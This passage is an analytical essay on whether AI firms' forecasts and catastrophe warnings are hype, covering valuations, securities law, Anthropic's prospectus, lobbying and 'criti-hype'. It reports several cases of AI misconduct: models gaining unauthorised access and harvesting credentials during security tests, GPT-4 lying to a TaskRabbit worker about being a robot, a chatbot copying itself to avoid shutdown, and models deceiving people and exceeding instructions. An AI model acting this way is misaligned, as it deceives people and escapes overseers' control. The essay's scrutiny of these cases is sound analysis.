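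| Anthropic, September 2025 | No new forecast among those listed earlier | $13 billion | $183 billion | Over $5 billion a year |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | "Country of geniuses" in one to three years, at about the same time | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion a year |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | No new forecast among those listed earlier | $122 billion | $852 billion | About $24 billion a year |
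| Anthropic, May 2026 | Mythos Preview withheld, a month earlier | $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion a year |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | AI-driven acceleration threshold met, nine days earlier | $81 billion | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price | $17.0 billion in the third quarter |

The timing of funding rounds is weak evidence that executives made these forecasts to raise money. Altman published his "few thousand days" essay nine days before OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion round, but the press had reported talks at a valuation of about $150 billion twelve days before the essay, so it can hardly have set that valuation. Amodei made his forecast about code a week after Anthropic announced its own funding round. He may have had the next round in mind, but AI companies raise money so often that the same could be said of almost any forecast.

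Leaders of AI companies also speak publicly so often that almost any funding round will have a claim near it. If a company makes a newsworthy claim once a month on average, at random times, the chance of at least one within a month before or after a given round is 86%. The table leaves out claims made in months without fundraising, which a fair test would also count.

A new model can lead to both a bold claim and an investment. Mythos Preview gave Anthropic something alarming to announce in April 2026, and it also gave investors a reason to expect more sales. Investors might have paid as much in May even if Anthropic had described the model blandly.

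Revenue growth explains much of the rise in valuations. Investors valued Anthropic at about 60 times its yearly revenue in March 2025, 37 times in September 2025, 27 times in February 2026, 21 times in May and 22 times at the share sale. This multiple fell by almost two-thirds while the claims became more dramatic. If the claims had been inflating the price beyond what the business justified, the multiple would probably have risen.

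The claims may still have raised Anthropic's valuation. Valuation multiples normally fall as a fast-growing company gets bigger, and Anthropic's might have fallen further if its leaders had made more modest claims about the future. The claims may also have increased revenue by attracting customers. But revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times what it had been a year before, so it is hard to argue that investors were paying mainly for the claims.

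### Adding ".com" to the name

Economists have a better way to measure what a statement is worth, called an event study. They compare a company's share price in the days around an announcement with the price that the whole market's movement would predict. The difference, called the abnormal return, is probably due to the announcement. The method needs a daily share price. OpenAI has none, and Anthropic had none until 19 November 2026, so nobody could use the method on most of the claims in the table.

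The closest classic example is from the internet boom. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied 95 companies that adopted internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares earned an abnormal return of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. Companies that had little to do with the internet gained about as much as real internet businesses, and the gains did not fade in the following months.

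A word alone can therefore add a great deal to a share price, at least for small companies during a mania. The large investors who fund OpenAI and Anthropic can see the accounts before they buy and are probably harder to fool, but they also know they may be able to sell to someone less careful.

Investors have also reacted to AI products. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) ranked listed US companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, shares in the highest-ranked companies returned about 0.4 percentage points more a day than shares in the lowest-ranked. Anyone could try ChatGPT, so investors were responding to evidence, not just a promise, though they could still have overreacted.

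There is less research on AI washing, the practice of exaggerating a company's use of AI. In 2019 MMC Ventures, a London investment firm, examined 2,830 European start-ups classified as AI companies and found evidence that AI mattered to the product in only about 60% of them. Some of the other 40% had never claimed to use AI, and outside databases had often given them the label. MMC also found that start-ups labelled as AI companies attracted 15 to 50% more funding than other software companies, but the label may not explain all of that difference, because real AI companies may have deserved more money.

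### Praise, forecasts and false statements

US securities law treats boasts, forecasts and statements of fact differently. Courts call vague praise "puffery" and usually dismiss lawsuits over it, on the grounds that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" may well count as puffery, because a court would have trouble deciding whether a statement that vague was false.

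Forecasts have more formal protection under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Shareholders generally cannot win a lawsuit over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and attached meaningful warnings, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Tesla shareholders who accused Musk and the company of exaggerating its self-driving technology, partly because some of the statements concerned future plans.

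The legal protection for forecasts covers only companies that already report to the securities regulator, and it excludes initial public offerings. OpenAI could not rely on it as a private company, and neither could Anthropic for its prospectus. Courts have a similar but less certain doctrine, under which specific warnings can protect a company from liability for a nearby forecast. This gives companies a strong reason to surround any optimistic statement in a prospectus with pages of risks.

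A company can also face legal claims over an opinion. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration document is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. The company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would want to know. If a company wrote that it expected AGI within two years while its own researchers had concluded that this was very unlikely, investors could have a case even though nobody can yet say when AGI will come.

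False statements of fact carry the most risk. If a company tells investors that its model passed a test it failed, investors and the regulator can sue for fraud if they show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The rules for a prospectus are stricter. If an important fact is false or missing, the company is liable without investors having to prove intent, and its directors and banks are also liable unless they show that they checked with reasonable care.

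Courts look at whether a speaker believed an opinion and whether a factual statement was true, and much less at whether the speaker stood to profit. A motive to lie can help to prove fraud, but courts do not usually treat wanting a high share price as enough on its own, because almost every company that sells shares wants one.

### The companies that got caught

US authorities have acted against several companies for exaggerating what their AI could do. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, brought most of these cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, brought the one against DoNotPay.

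| Company | Claim | What the authorities alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It did not have that ability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| DoNotPay, 2024 | It offered "the world's first robot lawyer" | It never tested whether the service was as good as a human lawyer | $193,000 payment |
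| Presto Automation, 2025 | Its AI took drive-through orders without human help | People had to help with most orders | SEC order, no fine |
| Nate, 2025 | Its AI completed online purchases | Workers in the Philippines did it by hand | Fraud charges against the founder |

All five cases concerned what a product could do at the time. Investigators could check whether Nate's software completed purchases by looking at how orders went through. They have no similar way to show that AGI will not arrive by 2028. Exaggerating about the future is therefore safer for chief executives than exaggerating about a current product, which may be one reason so many of them talk about the future.

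The penalties for Delphia, Global Predictions and DoNotPay were also too small to deter a large AI company. A fine of $225,000 is tiny compared with an $81 billion share sale. Shareholder lawsuits and the prospect of prison could deter such a company, and damages in those lawsuits can grow with shareholders' losses. Prosecutors say Nate's founder raised more than $40 million with his claims.

### An inquiry into marketing and safety

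The FTC can act against business practices that are unfair or deceptive to consumers without having to show that investors lost money. It expects companies to have evidence for a factual advertising claim before they make it. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential safety risks, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026).

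Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for their marketing materials and for documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October, the day Anthropic's prospectus became public, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies had received such demands too (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence, and it had not accused either company of breaking the law.

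The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI firms of spreading panic to win rules that would keep out smaller rivals, but he has also said that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. These positions can be consistent, because a company could exaggerate a distant catastrophe while neglecting break-ins involving its models today. But the more evidence the agency finds that models are dangerous, the harder it will be to argue that the companies' warnings were only a tactic.

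Under consumer law, companies face a more direct legal risk from claiming that a product is safe than from claiming that it is dangerous. A parent may give a child a chatbot because the company called it safe, and the child can be harmed if it is not. The same day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. It is harder to see how an exaggerated warning would deceive customers, unless they bought the product because the warning made it sound powerful.

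### Ninety-four pages of risks

Anthropic's prospectus contains the longest public statement of risk by any frontier AI company that has sold shares. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives the length of the risk section as about 94 of roughly 300 pages. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) gives it as 93 of 335, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which owns xAI. The section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for the same section of Meta's prospectus.

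The comparison with Meta makes Anthropic look more unusual than it is. Meta, then called Facebook, was a social network company when it went public in 2012. The same Axios chart gives 50,400 words for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and is not widely seen as a threat to humanity. Anthropic's section is about four and a half times as long as Meta's but less than one and a half times as long as Quantinuum's. Much of it covers ordinary risks, such as losing important staff, running short of computing power or depending on a few large customers, and similar warnings appear in almost any technology company's filing.

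The famous sentence is more cautious than the headlines. It begins by noting that "concerns have been raised" within Anthropic and by other researchers, regulators and companies, then says that sufficiently advanced AI could pose these risks if developers do not use appropriate safeguards. Anthropic took almost no legal risk by including it, because people inside and outside the company undoubtedly have raised concerns, so the sentence would be true even if AI were harmless. The State of AI had argued shortly before the filing that Anthropic could talk about existential risk with little consequence until it had to do so in a securities document. That would be right if Anthropic had written that its models might kill everyone and given a probability.

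Anthropic's leaders have been much blunter outside the prospectus. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25%, according to Nolan, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put it above 10% within the decade. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus plays down existential risk, mentioning it only briefly and in the passive voice, but Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of share sales. Both are right, since the warning is extreme for a securities filing but milder than what Anthropic's leaders have said elsewhere.

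Anthropic also had a legal reason to include the warning, whether or not its leaders believed it. A company must tell investors about important risks, and shareholders who lose money can sue if it left one out. If the company disclosed the risk, it can reply that they knew. Because the warning protects the company, it is weak evidence of what its leaders believed. Even a company that thought extinction absurd would probably include the warning if its chief executive had discussed the risk in interviews.

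The specific disclosures are better evidence. Anthropic reported that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and saw an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to escape oversight. These are statements of fact, and the company is liable if they are false or leave out something important.

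Companies have a legal reason to give this kind of detail, because describing something as a possibility when it has already happened can mislead investors. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for writing that others might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so.

Even a vague warning can hurt Anthropic in court. The company tells investors that its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). If someone used Claude to build a weapon, victims could quote the prospectus to show that Anthropic had foreseen the danger. The warning therefore protects the company against lawsuits from shareholders but exposes it to lawsuits from almost everybody else. Anthropic also doubts that it could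 insure itself fully, since the whole insurance industry might not have enough money to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its position on safety, as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Some of this has already happened. After Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The refusal cost Anthropic business, so it is much better evidence of conviction than the risk factors in the prospectus. But it concerned how people use AI, and someone could object to autonomous weapons without thinking that AI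 might wipe out humanity.

The prospectus covers only harm that would end up costing shareholders money. The length of its risk section is a poor guide to how much harm Anthropic expects, because something that seriously harms other people may pose little risk to investors. Chakravorti notes that the prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He would like Anthropic to publish a second document about the harm to everyone else.

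An investor could believe the warning completely and still buy Anthropic's shares, because refusing to buy them would give no protection from a catastrophe that killed everyone. The success of the sale therefore doesn't show that investors thought the warning was nonsense. The $81 billion is evidence of what they expect Anthropic to earn in the futures where people survive.

A warning in the prospectus can give investors who take it seriously a reason to buy as well as a reason to worry. Anthropic warns that AI which speeds up its own development could advance faster than the company can make it safe. Mowshowitz reads this kind of self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

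A risk factor also doesn't oblige a company to do anything about the risk. When trading opened, Amodei promised to develop AI slowly enough to be confident that it was safe, "taking as long as is necessary". He and the other founders have considerable freedom to keep that promise. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects. These arrangements would make it easier for Anthropic to resist investors who wanted a dangerous model released, but they do not require it to hold one back.

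## Are warnings of catastrophe a sales pitch?

In April 2026, the month Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, Sam Altman accused the company of "fear-based marketing". Five months later Altman's company, OpenAI, delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's release and planned to offer the model's hacking abilities to selected testers first. In October, in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI's models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and that nobody had yet worked out how to confine superhuman models safely.

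If restricting a dangerous model is marketing, OpenAI was soon doing it too. Altman may have learned something in between, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that summer. He has also made reassuring statements about his own motives. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports him saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports his remark that if the share price drops, "then it falls". These statements were as easy for him to make as the accusation, so none of them is much evidence about either company.

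Many people without a rival product make the same accusation as Altman, but they mean different things by it, any of which could be true without the others. Some say that warnings make AI look powerful and so help to sell it. Others say that talk of distant catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI does now, or that it frightens governments into rules that suit the biggest companies. A separate complaint is that the critics themselves may spread the companies' hype by repeating their claims in an alarmed voice.

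### Danger as an advertisement

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) makes the clearest case that warnings of catastrophe help sell AI. He argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. He suggests buyers will assume that such a technology can also handle routine work such as email. Gary Marcus made a similar charge about Mythos. In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, a *New York Times* essay from June 2026, Newport complains that companies solemnly describe the harm their models will do while acting as if they could not prevent it.

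Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks a warning can work as a sales pitch, "intentional or not", even if it is sincere and correct. He doesn't say that the warnings are false or that the speakers are lying. That makes his claim more plausible but harder to test, because evidence about what the speakers believe can't count against it. Testing it requires evidence about how the warnings affect buyers.

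Serazio's own research suggests that AI companies mostly don't use fear in their advertising, though one would expect them to if they sold through fear. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. In the advertisements he describes, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter or helps with a eulogy. Companies seem to prefer reassurance when they pay for the audience and choose every word, although investors and corporate security departments may respond to danger differently from television viewers.

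The sales-pitch theory explains warnings about hacking fairly well, but it explains warnings about disobedience badly. A warning that a model can break into well-defended networks shows a bank's security team what the model could do for it, whereas a warning that a model deceives people and exceeds its instructions gives the bank a reason to keep it away from its accounts. OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over problems of the second kind, and it is hard to see whom that was supposed to attract.

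*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides some experimental evidence on whether warnings make AI seem more capable. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across topics.

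People who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. This is what Serazio would expect, but the effect is small and the question is narrow. Somebody who has just read that AI might wipe out humanity could well rate it as more capable of doing so and still think it useless for everyday tasks like email. The second study also measured how powerful people thought AI was, which is more relevant, but the published article doesn't report the results.

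A live event can have a bigger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion on the subject at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and the people who knew least beforehand changed their estimates most. The respondents had chosen to attend, and they answered straight after the event. Afterwards 96% of them agreed that the risk should be a global priority, which is an odd reaction for a company to seek if it is trying to sell AI.

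Alarming vocabulary alone seems to influence opinion less. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested human-like descriptions of AI systems and found only modest immediate effects on opinions, including about whether people might lose control of AI.

None of these studies measured whether a warning makes anyone more willing to buy, and there seems to be no published experiment that does. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by showing several hundred corporate software buyers the same product description, including the developer's warning for half of them, and asking how much they would pay. Until someone does, the claim that fear sells is a reasonable guess about investors and security customers but a rather poor one about everybody else.

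### People with nothing to sell

Many people who give these warnings don't profit from AI companies, and some have given up money to speak. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 mainly so he could criticise the industry freely. The most widely read case is that of Jacob Coxon, a researcher aged 27 who worked on the early training of models and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026.

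In seven posts on X, Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said AI developers sincerely feared that their technology might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to *I Agree With Jacob*, an entry on a personal blog (Paddo, 2026), Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for a well-known resignation from OpenAI in 2024.

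Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he could profit from his own warning if frightening people raised the value of AI companies. But he also wrote that the remedy might require a temporary ban on improving models, which nobody trying to raise OpenAI's share price would ask for.

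Sceptics noticed that *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his posts, and that three AI policy accounts shared the posts within 15 minutes. This shows that he planned his announcement, but it is no sign that a company was behind it. Paddo reasonably compares the timing to an ordinary press embargo, which anyone who wants an audience might arrange.

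The replies from Coxon's former colleagues were more unusual than his resignation. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

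Amodei's agreement is the weakest of these as evidence, because he accepted Coxon's fears but not the remedy. In an essay published the day before, he had written that pacing AI development did not mean halting training. Hubinger's reply is better evidence, because it embarrassed his employer while the company was preparing to go public. Coxon gave up a job and probably a great deal of money. All this is very hard to explain as advertising, and Coxon's main claim, that people inside the companies really are afraid, is well supported. But their fear doesn't show that they are right. They had seen no inside proof that AI would cause extinction, and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal estimate.

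The fear is also older than the products. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, from 2023, traces much of it to LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Shane Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in an interview there in 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old and had nothing to sell. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He joked the same year that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. These men can't have invented the worry to promote chatbots that did not exist, though they may have discovered later that it helped.

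Warnings also hurt the companies, and a company that wanted only to look powerful could have found a less damaging way. They have brought Anthropic hostile attention from politicians and may be used against it in court. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He argued that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity's future, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Serazio calls AI deeply unpopular, though people also dislike it for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as worry about their jobs.

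A safety researcher who owns no shares in AI companies may still work for an organisation that benefits when those companies do well. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In September 2026, the next wave of such funding depended on two AI companies going public. That gives researchers at these organisations a reason to want the share sales to succeed, but not obviously a reason to call the product dangerous.

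### Does the apocalypse crowd out everything else?

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that people should attend to the harm AI causes now, such as wrongful arrests and fake pornography, instead of the end of humanity. In a related argument, the philosopher Shannon Vallor says in *The AI Mirror* (2024) that people handing over their judgement to machines that reflect our past is a greater danger than machines surpassing us. On this view, companies benefit when the public focuses on imaginary machines instead of the products they sell now.

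*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harm through its effects on investment, companies and politicians. Such talk supposedly increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate the policy debate while calling for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

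They found every step weak. For example, ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the alarm, without the alarm causing any investment. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their products, while playing down the risks. And attention to one danger doesn't always reduce attention to another. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so critics may give the verdict a little less weight. But each objection can be judged on its merits.

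Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test the distraction argument and did not find consistent evidence for it. Whatever headlines people had read, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely. The one hint of distraction came in the second study, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, this drop fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It did not appear in the third study, which was larger.

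*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* took this to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The researchers were more careful, with Hoes saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Reading five headlines in an online survey is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

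The experiments don't cover policymakers, who matter most to the argument. A citizen can worry about two risks at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time to examine them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, similarly argues that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

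Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that warnings of extinction drew governments' attention away from documented harms. Before 2023, he writes, European and American officials who spoke of AI risks meant documented ones such as discrimination. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. She later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril compares this with Elon Musk's earlier promotion of the hyperloop, an imaginary train in a tube, which he says was meant to block a high-speed railway in California.

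The language did change, but the laws didn't follow it. Lawmakers added duties for the most powerful general models to Europe's AI Act, but the version adopted in 2024 still banned uses such as social scoring and regulated AI in hiring and policing. When the Commission formally proposed delaying some of the rules in November 2025, it cited simplicity and competitiveness, not extinction. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophes, the opposite of what we would expect if the distraction argument were right. The comparison with the hyperloop doesn't support that argument either, because California kept building the railway.

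Present harms may even be easier to promote as a cause than the risk of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, whereas concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A company that wanted to avoid public pressure would then have some reason to talk about extinction instead.

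The shortage of attention also doesn't settle which danger deserves more of it. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, argues that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before it is worth discussing.

### Who wants the rules?

Regulation can protect large companies from smaller competitors. If a safety law cost every developer $2 million a year in lawyers, audits and paperwork, a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend a fifth of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.004%. The large company might gladly pay that to be rid of competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit.

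In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude, and Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, responded that people were using dubious studies to scare everyone so that governments would regulate open-source models "out of existence". Both men had interests of their own, since Sacks is a technology investor and Meta gave away its models, but their argument is still worth testing.

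If they are right, the companies that warn loudest should be lobbying for strict laws, especially laws that weigh on small rivals. Here is what they did about some of the main proposals:

| Proposal | What it would do | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force since 2024 | Ban some uses of AI, regulate risky ones and add duties for general models | OpenAI lobbied to keep general models out of the "high-risk" category |
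| A US licensing agency | Require a licence for the most capable models | Altman proposed it to the Senate in 2023; in 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Require safety plans and make developers liable for catastrophes | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
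| A ten-year US ban on state AI laws, 2025 (removed by the Senate) | Stop states from regulating AI | Amodei opposed it; OpenAI had asked for federal relief from state laws |
| California's SB 53, 2025 (signed) | Make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |

OpenAI's record doesn't fit Sacks's theory, because its leaders warned of extinction and then mostly resisted binding rules. Anthropic's fits better, since it has supported some regulation, but the law it backed, SB 53, burdens Anthropic and spares start-ups. The law's main duties apply only to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The burden on Anthropic is small, because it already published a safety policy.

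LeCun's narrower point about open models is stronger. Early drafts of SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for modified versions of their models. A company that sells access can monitor what customers do, but one that publishes the weights can't. The same duty would therefore have been much harder for Meta to meet than for Anthropic, even if nobody wrote it to hurt Meta.

The industry's political money also went mainly towards opposing restrictions on AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that political groups with Silicon Valley backing were trying to minimise such restrictions, and that a wave of viral videos about AI's dangers could cause them problems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the main donors to Leading the Future, among the largest of these groups. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to a group on the opposite side. If the industry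 were using fear to get the laws it wanted, its own campaign groups would have had little reason to worry about the videos.

Kayser-Bril's accusation is nearly the opposite of Sacks's. He thinks the companies use fear to escape regulation. Most industries faced with damaging evidence, he writes, followed the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in 1953 and decided to call for more research. He argues that AI companies instead talk up a danger so large and distant that today's problems look small and only the companies seem able to handle it. He admits that this strategy is new and that even the nuclear industry never tried it. Denial worked for the cigarette makers for decades, so an alternative explanation for why AI companies don't rely on it is that many people there believe their own warnings.

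The strongest version of the charge combines the two. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes how a company can appear to call for regulation of some terrible future system while avoiding regulation of the "lesser" ones it sells. OpenAI did something very similar in 2023. Altman asked the Senate to license models more powerful than those then on the market, after his company had told European officials that its current models did not belong in the high-risk category. A company can hold both positions honestly, but together they were convenient for OpenAI. The charge is much harder to sustain against Anthropic, which in 2025 backed rules for models it was already selling.

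### The hired worker and the false excuse

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. He had in mind critics of social media who accepted the companies' boasts about their power to influence people but described that power with horror instead of delight. When a company boasts to advertisers that it can steer what people buy, a critic who says it controls our minds is repeating the boast and exaggerating it. *Research as Resistance* (2025) asks researchers who study how people use computers to consider their own part in such cycles of hype and criticism.

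A story about GPT-4 shows how this can happen. In March 2023 OpenAI published the model's system card, which included a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. GPT-4 needed to get past a captcha, the distorted picture that websites use to keep out bots, and it contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not and that it had a vision impairment, and the worker then helped.

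The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the story on American television in 2024 as proof that AI could already manipulate people. An interviewer called it terrifying. In Harari's version, GPT-4 failed at the puzzle and then hired a human on its own.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay from April 2026, compares this with the evaluators' transcripts. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a person to set up an account for it with a captcha-solving service. They told it that it had a TaskRabbit account, and gave it a credit card and a false name, Mary Brown. They also operated the TaskRabbit site for it. When GPT-4 lost track of the task halfway through, they supplied a line of reasoning stating that it couldn't solve captchas but the worker could.

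So GPT-4 came up with the lie, though not the plan. Nobody told it to claim a vision impairment, and according to the system card, when the researchers had it reason aloud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. Quanta Magazine plays this down, arguing that chatbots produce plausible text and that bad eyesight is a plausible reason for Mary Brown to need help. That may explain where the excuse came from, but the worker was still deceived.

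The essay suggests that OpenAI left out the prompts because a frightening story is "the best advertising money can't buy". This is a guess about motive, and the rest of the system card is evidence against it. The passage describing the scheme also reported that GPT-4 had been ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources, the main abilities the evaluators were testing for. A company that wanted to scare people would have had good reason to leave that out. Omitting the prompts was still a fault, because without them readers can't tell how much of the scheme GPT-4 came up with itself.

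Harari sells books and gains nothing when OpenAI's valuation rises, which is why the case fits Vinsel's description so well. OpenAI published an incomplete account once, and a critic of the industry then spread a more dramatic one for free. Hinton did something similar in 2025, when he told an audience in London that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine found the transcripts, which came from a test by Apollo Research. They show that researchers had instructed the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs, then given it an email that explained both the threat to that goal and how it might copy itself.

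The essay itself first misdescribed how the researchers had guided GPT-4, and the magazine corrected the passage on 14 April. Its conclusion that such stories are "marketing copy" also goes too far. A model that lies because someone gave it a goal is a hazard to anyone who deals with it, since users routinely give models goals. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom the essay quotes in support, also says that a system only playing a role could still have catastrophic effects if it has access to your bank account.

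Vinsel's complaint fairly describes people who repeat a company's anecdote without looking up the test, but not everyone who thinks AI is dangerous. It can apply just as well to critics of present harms who take a company's word that its software can replace a profession and then denounce the company for replacing it.

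## How can an observer weigh the next claim?

Most people who hear that AGI is two years away, or that a company has built a model too dangerous to sell, can't run a test themselves. They can still do better than trusting the company or assuming that it is lying. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the exact claim, its deadline and a test that it could fail.
2. Find out who can check it, and whether they need the company's permission.
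3. Look for things the company has done that would be costly if the claim were false.
4. Compare what the company tells the public with what it tells investors and regulators.
5. Look up how the speaker's earlier claims turned out.
6. Decide in advance what would change your mind.

The order saves effort because many claims fail once someone states them precisely or asks the right person, and then nobody has to guess at motives.

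### Ten problems that somebody had already solved

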